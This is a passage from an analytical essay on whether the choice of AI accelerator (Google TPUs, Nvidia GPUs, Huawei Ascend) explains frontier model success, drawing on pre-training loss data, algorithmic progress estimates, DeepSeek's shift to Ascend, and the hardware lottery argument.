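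The loss measures a model after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. The table lists OpenAI's losses alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, both as reported by 机器之心. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
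|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |

The data mostly support what Patel and colleagues said about OpenAI's pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, but OpenAI released it as a research preview and withdrew it from its API within months.

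Nvidia's chips were not necessarily the obstacle. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, so OpenAI could improve its pre-training without TPUs. It seems to have found a cheaper way to get better models, since o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's loss also stayed flat for a while. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279, according to 机器之心, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so only the trends are comparable. Anthropic had access to TPUs at the time. Two leading developers with different chips therefore both had a flat loss, which may be because both chose to put effort into reinforcement learning.

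Gemini 3's lead on Epoch's index was also small and brief. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 and the previous record holder, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.3, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5.2 Pro took the record 23 days later with 155.1. If OpenAI's data are right, the base model behind GPT-5.2 Pro predicted text about as well as GPT-4.

OpenAI's pre-training then improved quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, during the faster decline, and OpenAI trained it on Nvidia GPUs, so the company had got past its difficulty without changing to TPUs.

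There are some doubts about the loss data. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sharp bend in the curve could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase calls that unlikely but possible.

With Gemini 3, Google proved that a company can train one of the world's best models without Nvidia's chips, which was useful information for anyone deciding whether to rent TPUs. To prove that TPUs are better than GPUs, Google would have had to do something that an equally skilled and well-funded team couldn't do on GPUs.

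### Compute and algorithms as rival explanations

Anthropic's figures suggest that the size of the final training run matters less than people thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's pre-training losses, published in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier.

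A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take Anthropic about two and a half days on the roughly 1.2 million H100e it was using at the end of 2025, at 40% utilisation. At the estimated costs per useful operation given earlier, the run would cost about $24 million on rented Ironwood chips and $50 million on GB300 GPUs. The $26 million difference is about 0.3% of the roughly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

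Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cheaper chip helps with all three, and the saving lets a developer run about twice as many experiments for the same money if it can get the chips.

Anthropic has a reason to stress algorithms. It wants US regulators to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations for a model to fall under their rules, and Kaplan wrote the post to argue that loss alone is a poor basis for limiting AI development. But the figures on training runs describe Anthropic's own models, so the company should know them well.

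Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same level of capability. If a new method lets a model trained with 10 units of compute match an older one trained with 30, that is threefold progress. *AI software progress*, also from Epoch AI, counts better data and training techniques as software progress, along with better algorithms.

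Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that nearly agree, at 3× to 4× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher estimate includes post-training and measures how quickly developers can match an existing capability. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train on a better model's answers.

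These rates make it possible to express the saving from a chip as a head start in algorithms. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, Anthropic pays 52% less for useful computing on Ironwood than on a GB300, so it gets about 2.1 times as much for its money. The number of months of progress that this equals is

months = 12 × ln(2.1) ÷ ln(yearly progress)

| Yearly progress in algorithms | Months of progress equal to the chip's advantage |
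|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 |
| 4 times | 6 |
| 16 times | 3 |
| 60 times | 2 |

At the lower rates, a developer on Nvidia GPUs could offset the TPU's cost advantage by being six to eight months ahead in methods. A lead that large is hard to keep, because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and competitors copy what works. The TPU's cost advantage lasts longer, but rivals can also get it by renting TPUs.

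Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations of that period one at a time from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together, the innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. The researchers traced most of the remaining gain to the change from recurrent networks to Transformers, whose advantage grows with compute, so a developer with few chips would have seen little reason to switch.

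OpenAI's loss data don't show how much of its recent progress came from compute. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against the number of operations in each training run. Outsiders could then tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra predicts text better because OpenAI used more compute or because it found better methods.

### A forced change of chip in China

China provides the closest thing to a natural experiment. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful accelerators to China, giving companies there a strong reason to switch chips even if they preferred Nvidia's. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend.

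DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The problems, which included unstable hardware and weaker software, delayed the model.

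The highest score on Epoch's index rose by 12.5 points in the ten months to June 2026, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, a developer that lost six months to a failed switch to another chip would end up about 7 points behind where it would otherwise have been, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the model it overtook.

The table shows what the companies and press reports say about work on Ascend.

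| Developer | Model | Work on Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE (2025), 718 billion weights | All of the training, on about 6,000 chips |
| DeepSeek | R2 (2025) | Training attempted and abandoned; inference |
| Zhipu | GLM-Image (2026), an image generator | All of the training |
| Huawei-led team | A DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights (2026) | Post-training only, on about 1,000 chips |
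| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash (2026) | Inference |
| DeepSeek | V5 | Training reportedly planned for 2027 |

Huawei's paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) is the best evidence that Ascend chips can train a large language model from start to finish. It reported a utilisation of 30%, the same as SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb for Nvidia GPUs, and a model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. Huawei was testing its own chip and model, so the results show what a team could do with complete knowledge of the hardware, which DeepSeek didn't have in 2025.

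Zhipu had a strong reason to switch because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. A year later, it announced GLM-Image as a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. An image generator needs far less compute than a frontier language model, so GLM-Image is a weaker test than Pangu.

Post-training DeepSeek's largest model was also only a partial test, because the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the figures came from the Shenzhen government and that the team used Ascend 910C chips. A 910C has roughly four-fifths of the peak speed of an H100, so a thousand of them equal about 800 H100s, a fifth of one of the pods on which Google trained Gemini 2.5. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*,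 wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers were doing well in inference but struggling with training.

DeepSeek has since put a lot of work into software for Huawei's Ascend chips. In September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, including those for matrix multiplication and for communication between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade between the two companies, since Huawei needs a frontier lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough compute. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

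In December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026). DeepSeek reportedly influences the design of Huawei's future chips too. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) calls the relationship closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer. Anthropic played a similar role for Trainium.

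DeepSeek's next model, V5, will be a better test. The company plans to train it on Huawei Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper's industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) reports that the chip will be the Ascend 950. If V5 arrives on time and DeepSeek keeps its place among its rivals, a skilled developer can replace Nvidia in about two years of work. If DeepSeek is late again, the chip probably matters more than the American companies' record suggests.

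Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because export controls limit both the number and the kind of chips. Shan and Patel explain that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks reach their target specifications, so the company sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. A Chinese developer that switches to Ascend may have less compute than it would with free access to Nvidia, and that alone could make its models worse.

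### The hardware lottery

The comparisons so far cover only which chip is best for existing models. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if other ideas are better. An idea that runs badly on the available chips gives poor results, so researchers drop it.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind modern ones by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for anyone to show what large networks could do. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats in images. A year later, researchers did a similar task with only two processor cores and four GPUs. Nvidia had developed GPUs for video games, so neural network researchers benefited from chips that other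 people had paid to develop.

Hooker worried that accelerators would make the problem worse. They speed up matrix multiplication so much that an idea which relies on other operations is at a big disadvantage. One of her examples is capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, which needed operations that accelerators ran slowly. Building a chip for such an idea takes years and a lot of money, and few people will fund one before the idea has worked.

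If she is right, the table of leading models leaves out the most important effect of chips. TPUs, GPUs and Trainium are all built around matrix multiplication, and all five developers in the table train Transformers. The fact that everyone uses the same basic kind of chip might matter a great deal, even if the choice among these chips might matter little. Gundlach and colleagues' findings fit this view, since the Transformer's advantage appeared only with the large amounts of compute that matrix chips made affordable.

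Hooker's argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe the models that researchers would have built with other chips. Ideas also fail for reasons unrelated to hardware, and chips change to suit successful ideas. Mixture-of-experts models ran awkwardly on TPUs at first, and Google later gave the TPU 8i a new network layout that suits them. That change took several years and came only after the models had succeeded on older chips, so this example supports Hooker's view about new ideas as much as it contradicts it.

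Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, offers a reason to expect chips to become more flexible. In this model, a designer decides what share x of a chip to give to special circuits, which do one fixed job R times as efficiently as programmable ones. A share S of the work keeps producing better results as it gets more compute, and Lu assumes that this part needs programmable circuits because its methods keep changing. The time to do all the work is

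T(x) = (1 − S) ÷ (1 + (R − 1)x) + S ÷ (1 − x)

Suppose the special circuits are ten times as efficient as the rest of the chip. If half of the work keeps changing, they should take up 17% of the chip, and the work then takes 20% less time. If 80% of the work keeps changing, they should take up only 5%, and the saving falls to 2%. At 90% or more, they aren't worth including. In general, special circuits are worth including only if S, the share of the work that keeps changing, is less than 1 − 1/R, where R is how many times as efficient they are.

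Lu uses the TPU as an example of specialising at the right level, because Google built it for dense matrix arithmetic in general rather than for one type of network. Lu's model is deliberately simple, and nobody has measured S and R for a real accelerator. But it helps explain why TPUs and GPUs have become more alike, since both must handle the same changing workloads. As they become more alike, a developer's choice between them can explain less about which AI models succeed.

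### A study that could settle it

A good experiment would train the same model on different chips and compare the cost of reaching the same loss. The published tests don't do this. MLPerf lets each company tune its own entries and leaves out cost, and Kishnani and colleagues trained one small set of weights once on each chip.

The study could use two teams, one expert in TPUs and one in Nvidia GPUs, with the same data and the same budget for engineers. Each team would train models in two ways:

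- **Same recipe:** both teams train an identical model, which isolates the cost of the chip and its software.
- **Own recipe:** each team redesigns the model to suit its chip, within the same budget.

The difference between the two sets of results would show how much developers gain by fitting a model to a chip. If both teams' redesigned models beat the common one using different methods, that would also be evidence for the hardware lottery.

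Because the value of an algorithm depends on the amount of compute, the teams should work at several sizes, such as 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and repeat each run three times to measure random variation. At the estimated prices, the compute for all of these runs would cost about $5 million, and salaries would probably cost more. Ten times as much compute would bring the study closer to frontier size and still cost far less than a large developer spends in a day.

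Anthropic is in the best position to run such a study, because it already trains on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs and has engineers who know all three. It has little reason to publish the results, because its suppliers would learn how much it depends on each of them and could use that in price negotiations. A government laboratory or a university with money from several chipmakers could do a smaller version.

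The experiment would measure the cost of training, which is only one way a chip can affect success. A developer also needs a reliable supply and software that doesn't slow down its researchers. A study could measure those effects by comparing DeepSeek's progress before and after V5 with that of Chinese developers that continue to train on Nvidia GPUs. Both groups face the same export rules, so a gap that opens after the change of chip would be easier to attribute to Ascend than a difference between Google and OpenAI would be to attribute to the TPU. The study would need data on how much compute each developer had, which Chinese companies seldom disclose.
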